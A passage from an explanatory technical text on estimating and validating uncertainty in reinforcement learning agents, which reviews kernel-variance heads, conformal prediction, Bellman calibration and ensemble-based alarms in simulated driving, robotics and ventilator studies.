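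For a whole network, Σ has a row and a column for every weight, so engineers often apply the approximation to the last layer only. A DQN's last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If φ(s) is the list of features in state s, the variance of the Q-value is φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s).

Suppose the truck's network has two features, one for ordinary gaps between cars and one for oncoming traffic. The training data contain thousands of gaps but only a few frames of oncoming traffic, so the curvature is 100 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second. Each weight's variance is the inverse of its curvature, which gives 0.01 and 4. If the weights vary independently, a familiar state with features 3 and 0 gives the Q-value a variance of 3² × 0.01 = 0.09, or a standard deviation of 0.3. A state with features 0 and 1.5 gives a variance of 1.5² × 4 = 9, or a standard deviation of 3.

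The approximation requires L to be a negative log-likelihood, with or without a term for the prior. Bui, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that the usual loss for diffusion models, which generate actions by removing noise step by step, may not meet this condition. They instead apply the approximation to a loss that weights the log-probability of each action by its Q-value, and use the result to guide exploration during fine-tuning.

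The agents in the earlier examples have similar problems. A DQN's squared error matches a log-likelihood with normally distributed noise, but its targets include the network's own estimates, so the approximation would treat those estimates as observed data. PPO's objective isn't a log-likelihood.

### Distance from the training data

A simpler approach is to measure how far a state's features lie from those of the training states. The Mahalanobis distance does this relative to the usual spread of the features:

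d(z)² = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of features for the new state, and μ and S are the mean and covariance of the features in the training data. If a feature has a standard deviation of 3, a difference of 3 from the mean adds 1 to d². If its standard deviation is 0.5, the same difference adds 36. Measuring the distance to the nearest training states instead works better when the training data form several separate clusters.

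Both versions fail if the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, which researchers call feature collapse. For example, if the CoinRun agent's network had learned to ignore the coin, its features could be almost identical wherever the coin was. The distance would then be small even on the levels where the agent ran past the coin.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, usually one that favors functions with similar outputs for nearby inputs. Its variance at a point measures how uncertain the function's value is there, given the data. This variance depends on how many training states are nearby and how much they overlap, and an engineer can calculate it from the features of a trained network.

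### Kernel-variance heads on a robot policy

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße et al., October 2026) tested this idea on SmolVLA, a small model that controls a robot arm. SmolVLA takes two camera images, a written instruction and the arm's position, and outputs the next 50 movements. It learned by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards, but the method needs only features and training inputs, so an auditor could also apply it to a reinforcement learning agent.

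The added component, which they call a kernel-variance head, computes

u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

where z is the new observation's features after rescaling and Z is the collection of features from the training demonstrations. The kernel k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²) measures similarity. It is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the length ℓ. K holds the similarities between all pairs of training observations, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant.

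With a single training observation, the formula reduces to 1 − k²/(1 + λ). If λ = 0.001, the score is 0.001 at the training observation, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.9999 at a distance of 3ℓ. More observations nearby lower the score further.

The formula contains no actions, rewards or outcomes, so it measures how well the demonstrations cover a situation, not whether the robot will handle it. Fitting a head takes one pass of the training observations through the frozen policy and one matrix factorisation, which took well under a second for about 1,500 observations on a graphics processor. The policy needs no retraining, and its actions stay the same.

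Keller and colleagues tested two heads, one on features from SmolVLA's vision-language part and one on features from the part that generates movements. They compared these with scores based on disagreement between two separately trained policies. They ran the test on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, with three random seeds. They scored the policies first when they had seen demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks, and again after ten rounds of extra training on randomly chosen demonstrations.

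One test correlated each task's average uncertainty with how often the robot failed at it. Another ranked starting situations by uncertainty and referred the most uncertain ones to a stronger policy trained on demonstrations of all the tasks. The referral score is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for the best ranking possible in hindsight.

| Score | Policies needed | Rank correlation with task failure | Referral across all tasks | Referral within each task | GPU-minutes to score 500 starts |
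|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance, vision-language features | 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Kernel variance, movement features | 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 8.9 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 38.8 |
| Generative uncertainty | 2 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 13.8 |
| Count of demonstrations per task | none | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0 | none |

The heads did about as well as the two-policy scores with much less computation. The difference is larger when the policy keeps training, because the second policy has to train too. Each round of updating and scoring added about 1 minute of computation for the vision-language head and 44 minutes for velocity-field disagreement, which also needed about four hours of initial training for the second policy. Choosing new demonstrations with the vision-language head gave a final success rate of 65.7%, compared with 61.9% for velocity-field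 disagreement and 54.7% for random choice. These results come from three seeds, which are too few to rank the uncertainty-based methods.

The last row of the table undermines the benchmark, because a score that doesn't estimate uncertainty matched or beat every other score on the tests across tasks. That score is just the number of demonstrations of each task that the policy had trained on. At the start, the robot succeeded in 70–88% of attempts at the three tasks it had seen and almost always failed at the other seven, so any score that can tell the two groups apart will do well. Keller and colleagues conclude that the benchmark mostly measures how well a score tells tasks apart. That ability is still useful, since nobody can count demonstrations for a situation that has no task label.

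No score did well within a task. After ten rounds, 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting situation, so even a good ranking would have looked poor. A ranking based on one observed attempt by each policy scored only 0.27 when tested on other attempts.

To get clearer differences within tasks, they trained new policies on all ten tasks and altered the inputs, for example by blacking out the wrist camera or rewording the instruction. The referral score within tasks rose to 0.46 for the movement head and 0.40 for both the vision-language head and velocity-field disagreement. This setting favoured referral because the stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of alteration. With the wrist camera blacked out, the stronger policy succeeded in 50% of attempts and the original policy in none.

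Heads on separate inputs can also help a developer locate a problem. When the researchers shifted the arm's reported position by 3 centimetres, a head on the position alone detected every case, while the vision-language head did no better than chance. Mild image noise raised the scores of the wrist-camera heads without lowering the robot's success rate, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the robot will fail.

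The tests covered one model in simulation and used the stronger policy in place of a human helper. They left out distance measures that need equally little compute, so it isn't clear how much the Gaussian-process formula improves on plain distance.

### What calibration requires

Keller and colleagues use "calibration" to mean the correlation between uncertainty and success. This is weaker than the usual meaning, because a score can rank tasks perfectly without being a probability. For example, a kernel variance of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of failure.

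A prediction f(X) of an outcome Y is calibrated if

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

For instance, among all the overtakes to which the truck's display gives a 70% chance of success, 70% should succeed. For intervals, the corresponding quantity is coverage, the probability that the interval C(S) contains the return G:

coverage = P(G ∈ C(S))

An auditor can estimate coverage on a test set. Width matters too, because an interval wide enough to contain every outcome has perfect coverage but is useless.

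### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns any network's predictions into intervals with a chosen coverage. An engineer sets aside data not used in training, measures the network's errors on that data, and uses one of the larger errors as the margin for new predictions.

Suppose the engineer has 99 held-out overtakes by the truck, each from a separate drive. For each one, the engineer takes the absolute difference between the predicted return and the return that followed, then sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. For n errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the margin is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With a 90% target, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 2.4, a new overtake with a predicted return of 9.0 gets the interval 6.6 to 11.4. (With the rewards from the first truck example, the return can't exceed 10, so the engineer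 could cut the interval off there without losing coverage.)

This works because, if the new overtake comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 100 cases would not change their joint probability. Under this condition, the intervals are valid for any network and any distribution of errors, but a bad network's intervals will be wide.

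The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of held-out drives. For a particular set of 99, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. Using more drives reduces this variation.

Coverage is also an average over states, which matters more to an operator. Suppose nine in ten overtakes happen on quiet roads, where the error is always below 2.4, and the rest happen in heavy traffic, where the error is always above 2.4. Coverage is then 90% overall, but 100% on quiet roads and zero in heavy traffic. In the earlier ensemble example, the familiar and strange states both had a mean Q-value of 9.0. This method would therefore give them the same interval, even though the members' estimates ranged from 5 to 14 in the strange state.

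An engineer can make the intervals wider in uncertain states, for example by dividing each error by the ensemble's standard deviation before sorting, but the guarantee would still hold only on average. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses a conformal threshold to put an ensemble's disagreement on a common scale across tasks, and describes this as a global scale factor, not a guarantee for each state. It also notes that coverage holds at calibration but not as the network continues training. An auditor would therefore have to recalibrate after every update.

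### Intervals for returns that nobody has observed in full

Reinforcement learning makes exchangeability hard to achieve. If the 99 errors came from 99 consecutive seconds of one drive, they would all reflect the same traffic and provide much less information than errors from 99 separate drives. If a developer changes the policy, the old errors come from a truck that drove differently.

Long horizons add another difficulty, because a log ends before the return is complete. Rewards more than 30 steps ahead make up 4% of the total weight with a discount factor of 0.9, but 74% with a discount factor of 0.99.

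Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, address all three problems. For the missing rewards, they add up the first k observed rewards and fill in the rest with a random draw from a learned distribution of returns:

G̃ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏG̃(sₖ)

Suppose k = 2, and the truck earns 0 and then 1. If the draw for the remaining return is 9.5, the estimated return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 9.5 = 8.6. If the prediction was 9.0, the error that goes into the sorted list is 0.4.

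The method draws random steps from the whole log, rather than consecutive ones, to reduce correlation. It corrects for a changed policy by drawing a step more often if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to reach that state and take the next k actions. Earlier methods weighted whole drives this way. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, the weight after 20 steps is about a million, and a few drives dominate the result. With k = 3, the weight is only 8. The method repeats the random draw many times and combines the resulting intervals.

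Gan and colleagues prove that, as the amount of calibration data grows without limit, coverage is at least 1 − α − Λ, where

Λ = ½ E|ŵ − w| + √(2Lγᵏ E[W])

The first term is the average error in the estimated weights ŵ. In the second, W is the distance between the learned and true distributions of returns in the worst state, and L is an upper limit on the probability density of the return. With perfect weights, γ = 0.9, k = 3, L = 0.2 and an average W of 0.1, Λ is 0.17, so a nominal 90% interval has guaranteed coverage of only 73%. An auditor can't calculate Λ in practice, because it depends on the true returns.

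The proof also assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and that these rules don't change over time. If the policy has changed, the old one must have given every action at least some minimum probability in every state. Logs from a DQN that always takes its highest-valued action would break this condition.

In a simulated environment with two states and a 90% coverage target, measured coverage rose from 87% with k = 1 to 94% with k = 8, whether or not the policy had changed. The intervals also widened, from 7.8 to 9.5 with an unchanged policy. Gan and colleagues recommend a k of 2 or 3, which gave 90–92% coverage. Intervals taken directly from the learned distribution of returns covered too few outcomes. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, coverage was close to 90%, but the intervals varied more.

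These tests changed the policy only slightly. In the two-state environment, the probabilities of switching state moved from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.8 to 0.7. The researchers also tuned one setting using simulated runs long enough to show the true return, which an auditor with only short logs could not do.

### Checking a critic against its own next prediction

An auditor who wants to know whether a critic's numbers are too high or too low can avoid complete returns altogether. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the unobserved return in the definition of calibration with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

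v(S) = E[R + γv(S′) | v(S)]

The auditor groups states by predicted value and checks each group's average. Suppose the critic predicts 9 for a group of states, the average reward that follows is 0.8, and the average prediction one step later is 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prediction should be 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.0, so 9 is too high. The correction procedure replaces 9 with 8 and corrects every other group the same way, without changing the network. These corrections also change the predictions for the next states, so the procedure repeats.

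This test is weak because errors can cancel within a group. If one junction is worth 10 and another 8, a critic can rate both at 9 and pass. Even a critic that gave every state the same value could pass. If the truck's average reward were 0.85, that value would be 0.85/(1 − 0.9) = 8.5.

van der Laan and Kallus show that the error in the values is at most √C/(1 − γ) times the sum of two quantities. One is the calibration error, and the other is the error that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the critic's outputs. C is at least 1 and measures how far the states the policy goes on to visit drift from those in the data. With γ = 0.9, a calibration error of 0.1 is therefore compatible with a value error of 1, even if C is 1 and relabelling could remove all the error.

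The guarantees assume bounded rewards, calibration data not used in training, and enough data on the actions the policy would take. They also require good estimates of either the action probabilities or the average outcome of each action. Unlike many earlier results, they don't require the network to be able to represent the true values.

In one simulation where the rewards had changed since training, a correction using 100 recent samples cut the critic's mean squared error by 37%. On logged data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best version of the correction reduced a better-trained network's calibration error by 21%. It barely changed the network's average error in predicting the next target, and two simpler versions could make calibration worse. The method corrects average predictions but doesn't produce intervals, so coverage can't be measured.

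### A ventilator agent and what its guarantee covers

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2024) applies conformal prediction to an agent that recommends ventilator settings in intensive care. The study uses the records of 29,270 patients, divided into four-hour periods. For each period, the agent chooses one of 343 combinations of air volume, pressure and oxygen level. The reward is +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 if not, with smaller intermediate rewards for changes in the patient's condition.

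The agent combines a DQN with a network that estimates P(a|s), the probability that a clinician would choose setting a for a patient in state s. The conformal step computes 1 − P(a|s) for each setting that clinicians chose in held-out records, then applies the ranking rule from the truck example to these values to find a threshold τ. The agent then picks the setting with the highest Q-value among those with P(a|s) ≥ 1 − τ. If τ were 0.97, the agent could choose only settings that clinicians would use with an estimated probability of at least 3%.

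Eghbali and colleagues describe the guarantee as the probability that the allowed set contains an optimal action "based on the dataset of experts' past experiences". They calibrated the set against the setting that the clinician recorded, which may not have been the best one. They chose α = 0.15, so the allowed set should include the clinician's setting at least 85% of the time. A set of all 343 settings would also meet this target. The agent can choose a setting in the set other than the clinician's, and the guarantee does not cover what happens to the patient if it does.

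The filter can also stop excluding settings when it is most needed. If no setting reaches the threshold, the agent chooses the one with the highest Q-value among all 343. With a 3% threshold, this would happen whenever the network spread its probability evenly, because each setting would get about 0.3%. An unfamiliar patient could produce such a spread, and the Q-values may be unreliable for the same patient.

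The calibration data weren't fully exchangeable either. They contained 23,605 periods from 2,927 patients, about eight per patient, and periods from the same patient are likely to be similar. If hospitals used the agent, the settings it chose would also change patients' conditions four hours later.

The reported 90-day survival rates are 83.9% for this agent, 81.7% for an earlier cautious agent and 74.9% for physicians. These are model estimates, because no patient received the agent's recommendations. The researchers trained another network to estimate each policy's value, then converted the values into survival rates using the outcomes of patients whom physicians had treated.

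For patients with extreme measurements, the agent's average Q-value stayed below 1, the highest possible return when only survival is rewarded, while a standard DQN's average exceeded 1. A value below 1 can still be an overestimate, since 0.9 could be far too high for a patient who is likely to die.

An auditor could check the conformal guarantee by counting how often the clinician's setting fell inside the allowed set in the 48,715 test periods. Eghbali and colleagues don't report this count, and even coverage of exactly 85% would not show that the agent's choices keep more patients alive.

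## Does high uncertainty warn of failure?

A vendor who says that an uncertainty score works may mean that it detects inputs unlike the training data, that it predicts failures, or that acting on it improves results. Each claim can be true while the others are false. A truck may safely pass a kind of vehicle it has never seen, so a score that detects unfamiliar inputs doesn't necessarily predict failure. A correct prediction of a crash is useless if it comes too late for the truck to stop. Most studies test whether a score detects unfamiliar inputs, but an operator mainly needs to know whether acting on it prevents accidents.

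### From a score to an alarm

To turn a score into an alarm, an engineer chooses a threshold and decides what happens when the score exceeds it. The agent can switch to a fixed fallback action, such as braking, or ask a person for help.

Engineers usually set the alarm threshold by recording uncertainty scores under training conditions and picking a value near the top of the typical range. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) uses the mean plus one standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this rule sets off the alarm in about 16% of familiar states.

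Even a much lower rate of false alarms can be a problem, because failures are rare. Suppose the truck makes 10,000 decisions in just under three hours, and 10 of them would lead to an accident. An alarm that catches nine of these and goes off in 1% of the other cases gives about 100 false warnings. If the fallback is hard braking, the truck brakes unnecessarily about 36 times an hour. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false alarms to 10 but catches only six of the ten mistakes. Which threshold is better depends on how much worse an accident is than an unnecessary stop.

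### A truck that brakes when its networks disagree

Hoel and colleagues built an alarm of this kind for their simulated highway truck. They trained ten networks with randomised priors, which gave ten Q-values for each action. After about four million training steps, the coefficient of variation for the chosen action settled at around 0.01 with little spread, so they set the threshold at 0.02. The finished agent considers only actions whose coefficient is below the threshold and takes the one with the highest mean Q-value. If no action qualifies, the truck stays in its lane and brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

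The agents were tested on 100 episodes generated in the same way as the training episodes. Both the ensemble and an ordinary DQN soon learned to avoid all collisions, although the DQN occasionally collided later in training. The alarm was off during these tests, so they don't show how often it would have made the truck brake unnecessarily.

For situations outside the training conditions, the researchers describe individual scenarios and don't give collision rates. When a vehicle approached head-on, the coefficient was consistently above 0.2, ten times the threshold. In another scenario, the truck was travelling at 25 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 300 metres ahead, with slower traffic blocking the next lane. No vehicle in the training traffic had a desired speed below 15 metres per second. The DQN braked too late, and the truck crashed.

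The ensemble's mean Q-values were also highest for keeping speed, which would have caused a collision. But as soon as the stationary vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, the uncertainty passed the threshold and the truck braked hard. Braking that hard from 25 metres per second, the truck needs about 78 metres to stop, so the warning came early enough. The gentler braking action, at 1 metre per second squared, would have needed about 312 metres.

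The researchers also tested a case where a slow vehicle blocked the truck's lane while a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second. The DQN pulled out and caused a collision. The ensemble also gave the highest Q-values to pulling out, but with a coefficient above 0.025. Braking gently in the same lane had a coefficient of about 0.015, so the truck braked, then changed lanes once the car had passed. The margin was small, and a threshold of 0.03 might have let the truck pull out.

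In both scenarios, the ensemble would have crashed if it had followed its mean Q-values alone. Acting on the disagreement can therefore prevent accidents, but a handful of chosen scenarios can't show how often it does. Hard braking also happens to be the right response to a stationary vehicle ahead, but it would be a poor one to a lorry following too closely.

### Collisions and delays at intersections

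Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, measured the alarm's effect over many episodes. Their simulated vehicle had to cross a road with up to four other vehicles. A quarter of these stopped at the intersection, and the rest drove on regardless. The coefficient of variation averaged about 0.04 in training conditions, with a 99th percentile of 0.15, so they set the alarm threshold at 0.2, ten times the value used for the same method in highway driving.

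The trained ensemble still collided occasionally in the 100 test episodes from training conditions, but it had no collisions with the alarm on. In one of the crashes without the alarm, the uncertainty rose steeply while the agent was failing to brake, well before the impact. The researchers attribute this to some situations being so rare in training that the networks have not yet learned to cancel their random priors there. An ensemble can therefore give useful warnings about rare events even when the environment hasn't changed.

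In the next test, the other vehicles drove at up to 20 metres per second, compared with 8 to 12 in training. The alarm prevented most of the collisions this would have caused, and it went off in more episodes as the speed increased.

These alarms respond to epistemic uncertainty, but a driver also has to deal with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) estimates both, using ten networks that each learn a whole distribution of returns. The aleatoric estimate is the variance of the distribution obtained by averaging the ten distributions quantile by quantile. The epistemic estimate is the variance of the ten distributions' means.

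In a simplified version, two networks each output three equally likely returns for pulling out at a junction. The reward is up to 10 for crossing safely and −10 for a collision.

| Situation | Network A | Network B | Mean | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wall hides the crossing road | −10, 8, 8 | −10, 8, 8 | 2 | 72 | 0 |
| A car approaches at an unfamiliar speed | 8, 8, 8 | −4, −4, −4 | 2 | 0 | 36 |

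Both networks predict the same risk behind the wall, but they disagree about the fast car.

The full agent follows its own policy only if both kinds of uncertainty are below their thresholds. Otherwise it stops before the intersection, if it still can. The thresholds are standard deviations of the return. Hoel, Wolff and Laine tested the agent on a 12-metre truck that had to give way at an intersection where obstacles blocked part of the view. They programmed the other cars to ignore the truck, which made collisions more frequent and differences between agents easier to measure. Each result below averages five training runs, each tested on the same 1,000 episodes.

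| Agent | Aleatoric threshold | Epistemic threshold | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | none | none | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble with priors | none | none | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| Ensemble Quantile Network | none | none | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble Quantile Network | 2.0 | none | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| Ensemble Quantile Network | 1.5 | none | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ensemble Quantile Network | 1.0 | none | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
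| Ensemble Quantile Network | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

With only an aleatoric threshold, the truck had to become so cautious that crossing took more than twice as long. Adding an epistemic threshold removed the last collisions for less than two seconds of extra delay. Even with zero collisions in 1,000 episodes, the true collision rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would be far too high for a real truck.

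The researchers also tested cars driving at up to 25 metres per second, faster than the 15 metres per second maximum in training. Without an epistemic threshold, collisions rose steeply. A strict threshold kept collisions close to zero, but the truck was still waiting at the 100-second limit in more episodes.

The number of networks and the strength of the random priors had little effect on how well the agent drove in training conditions, but with too few networks or priors that were too weak, it was much worse at flagging the fast cars. A developer who tunes these settings for return alone could therefore end up with an agent that drives well but gives poor warnings, so an auditor shouldn't take a high return as evidence that the warnings are reliable.

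### Benchmarks for unfamiliar states

The result of a driving test depends on the uncertainty estimate, the threshold and the fallback together. Detection benchmarks measure only how well the estimate separates familiar from unfamiliar states. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random unfamiliar state gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

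An uncertainty score with a high AUC can still be a poor alarm, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar states follow normal distributions with the same spread, then at an AUC of 0.9, a threshold that flags 1% of familiar states detects only about 30% of unfamiliar ones.

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019), the agent learned to walk from the left half of a small grid to a goal in the right half. The researchers then swapped the two sides. Bootstrapped ensembles gave higher uncertainty on the swapped grid throughout training, and adding random priors widened the difference. Monte Carlo dropout was unreliable because at some stages of training it gave the familiar grid the higher uncertainty, even in a version that learned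 its dropout rate from the data.

Their 2020 study tested a larger set of changes. They moved the start and goal a little further in each version of the grid, and moved the landing pad in a simulated moon landing. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar states caught. On the grid, ensembles scored from 0.674 for the smallest change to 0.958 for a large one, while dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738.

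The score of 0.674 is only slightly better than the 0.667 that a detector would get by flagging every state, if half the test states are unfamiliar. Some labels are also wrong for the smallest change, which shifts the ranges of start and goal positions by one column. Each range covers five columns, four of which also occurred in training. If positions are drawn evenly, 64% of the episodes labelled unfamiliar under this change have a start and goal that training could have produced. A perfect detector would correctly leave these episodes unflagged and get a low score as a result.

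Sedlmeier and colleagues also compared uncertainty with return, which is more relevant to predicting failure. With ensembles, average uncertainty rose as average return fell from one version of the environment to the next. With dropout, uncertainty fell sharply between two versions of the grid even though return also fell. The ensemble result shows that uncertainty can rank environments by difficulty, but not that it can identify the individual episodes in which the agent will fail.

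*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changes the gravity, masses and lengths in two simple control tasks and adds noise or blur to the images in the game Pong. It tests detectors only on the altered versions in which the trained agent fails. This choice makes the test more relevant to safety, but it leaves out changes the agent can handle, so a detector that flagged every harmless change could still get a perfect score.

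The researchers conclude that ensembles worked best overall, partly based on each method's best result in five trials. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the ensemble's best AUC was 0.993 when the pole was four times its normal length, but its average was 0.883. DropConnect, a variant of dropout that switches off weights instead of units, averaged 0.880. On Pendulum, the ensemble's best result was only 0.619. In Pong, ensembles were clearly better at detecting blur but about as good as DropConnect at detecting heavy noise.

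### Why ensembles struggle with PPO

Most of these results come from agents that learn Q-values. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, compared ways to estimate uncertainty in PPO on four simulated robots and four Atari games. To get unfamiliar states, they altered the physics of the robot simulations and used recordings of advanced game levels that the agents had not reached.

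PPO makes ensembles difficult because it learns from the policy's own recent actions. If four networks share their experience, each learns mostly from actions the other three chose. If they train separately, they can learn incompatible ways of doing the task. On a swimming robot, separately trained networks scored about 171 on average when one network chose the actions, but 0.38 when the program combined their outputs.

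Masksembles, a method from image classification, is a compromise between ensembles and dropout. It uses a small, fixed set of masks, each switching off a different part of one network. The resulting sub-networks share some units, and the engineer can adjust how many. Sharing more units keeps their behaviour similar, which helps PPO learn but makes their disagreement less informative.

The table averages Bykovets and colleagues' results over the eight tasks. It gives each agent's score relative to ordinary PPO and the AUC for detecting unfamiliar states from disagreement among the critics or the actors.

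| Method | Score relative to ordinary PPO | AUC, critics | AUC, actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masksembles | 86% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 67% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Monte Carlo DropConnect | 57% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble with shared experience | 19% | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Masksembles did best on both measures, but its agents still lost some performance. Most of the settings had been tuned for ordinary PPO. When Bykovets and colleagues tried 190 settings per method on the robots, the best Masksembles agents often came close to ordinary PPO agents. Adding more sub-networks improved detection but left rewards the same or slightly lower.

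The averages include some odd results. On a walking robot, the ensemble had an AUC of 0.97 but earned only 4% of the ordinary agent's score. Its policy had collapsed and produced so little variety in normal conditions that anything else was easy to recognise. On a four-legged robot, the ensemble's critics had an AUC of 0.17, meaning that familiar states got the higher uncertainty in about 83% of comparisons. Auditors should therefore check the agent's performance alongside its detection scores.

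The researchers also tested the entropy of the action probabilities, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. On the four Atari games, its AUC was between 0.45 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. One minus the highest action probability did no better. Both measures have the problem of equally good actions, and they also depend partly on the size of the bonus for high entropy that PPO training often includes.

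### Familiar states with unfamiliar consequences

Suppose the truck drives onto ice. Its speed and the gaps between cars look normal, but braking slows it less than it did in training. The members of a Q-value ensemble that receives only speeds and positions could still give identical estimates, because the inputs resemble those from training.

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods based on uncertain values miss changes in how the environment responds, while earlier methods that model those responses miss states the agent has rarely visited. They propose to detect both by checking each transition from one state to the next.

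Their detector trains five networks to compress and reconstruct the next state, given the current one. A large reconstruction error suggests that the transition was rare or absent in training. The detector works separately from the policy, so an auditor could add it to a finished agent if the training environment is available.

They tested it on four simulated tasks, with 1,000 unchanged episodes and 1,000 altered ones for each. Its overall AUC was between 0.76 and 0.88, the highest of the five methods on every task. Its main advantage over the method of Sedlmeier and colleagues was in altered environments. On the four-legged robot with altered forces, for example, its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.38 for the older method. For rare states in the normal environment, the two methods had similar scores on most tasks. But the comparison used the dropout version of the older method, which Sedlmeier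 and colleagues had found unreliable.

The detection guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests. To detect 90% of unfamiliar transitions, the program sorts the reconstruction errors from the training environment from lowest to highest and uses the one a tenth of the way up as the threshold. But nine tenths of the familiar errors are also above that threshold, so a single network would raise an alarm in about 90% of ordinary transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate brings many false alarms. To reduce them, their detector goes off only if all five errors exceed the threshold, which can also make it miss more real changes.

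The threshold depends only on data from the training environment, which can't show how large the errors will be elsewhere. The 90% figure holds for one network only if unfamiliar transitions are at least as likely as familiar ones to exceed the threshold. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about environments that nobody has sampled. Split conformal prediction could use the same data to give a different guarantee. With the threshold nine tenths of the way up the list, at most about 10% of familiar transitions would cause an alarm, but the method wouldn't guarantee how many unfamiliar ones would.

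### Asking an expert

Instead of braking, an uncertain agent can ask for help. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent that asks when the variance of its return is high. A second estimator, M, learns the expected square of the return, and the variance follows from

Var(R) = M(s, a) − Q(s, a)²

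An overtake that returns 18 or 2 with equal probability has a Q-value of 10 and an M of (324 + 4)/2 = 164, so its variance is 64. M can learn step by step, much like a Q-value, because squaring r + γR′ gives

M(s, a) = r² + 2γrQ(s′, a′) + γ²M(s′, a′)

for an observed reward and next state. (The formula printed in the paper omits the r in the middle term.) The agent needs no expert during training. In use, it follows the expert's action whenever the variance reaches a threshold, and its own policy otherwise.

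The tests used grid worlds in which the agent had to reach a goal. In two of them, the floor was slippery, so the agent moved in its chosen direction only 45% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The expert never slipped. In another, the agent saw only a 5-by-5 patch around itself and couldn't always tell where it was, while the expert saw the whole map. The agent used a limited number of calls to the expert at least as well as a conventional agent that had called the expert thousands of times during training.

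Singi and colleagues also checked whether the agent identified the right states in which to ask for help. They compared the five states where the agent estimated the highest variance with the five where variance was actually highest, which they found by running the policy many times. Four of the five matched in a world with traps and in the one with limited vision. Only one matched in a world with a risky shortcut, so an agent limited to five requests there would have made most of them in the wrong states.

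These results show that acting on a score can improve outcomes when the expert is always right and immediately available. A human operator may need several seconds to understand the situation and may still make a mistake. The variance here also measures how much returns vary by chance under the current policy, not a lack of training data, so the agent requests help where it has learned that outcomes vary. If every attempt from a state ended in a collision worth −10, the variance would be zero and the agent would not request help, even though an expert who knew another route could help a great deal.

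### Harmless novelty and confident mistakes

High uncertainty often occurs where nothing is wrong. The four-legged robot in the PPO study starts each episode in the air, where its critics disagreed noticeably. Its actions hardly matter until it lands, so a fallback or a call for help would be wasted. Mild image noise also did little harm to the scores of Keller and colleagues' robot arm. Benchmarks can reward such unnecessary alarms. Prashant and colleagues drew altered values at random from ranges that included the training values, so some changes may have been too small to affect the agent, but a detector still lost points for not flagging them.

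Agents can also fail where uncertainty from lack of data is low. In a low-traffic version of the hidden intersection, Hoel and colleagues found that an agent trained for the highest average return drove through at full speed and collided in 10.8% of episodes. These were ordinary training conditions, and the agent's return distribution showed the risk of a crash. Another agent, trained to maximise the average of the worst half of its returns, slowed down and collided in 0.1% of episodes, but took 24.0 seconds instead of 15.8.

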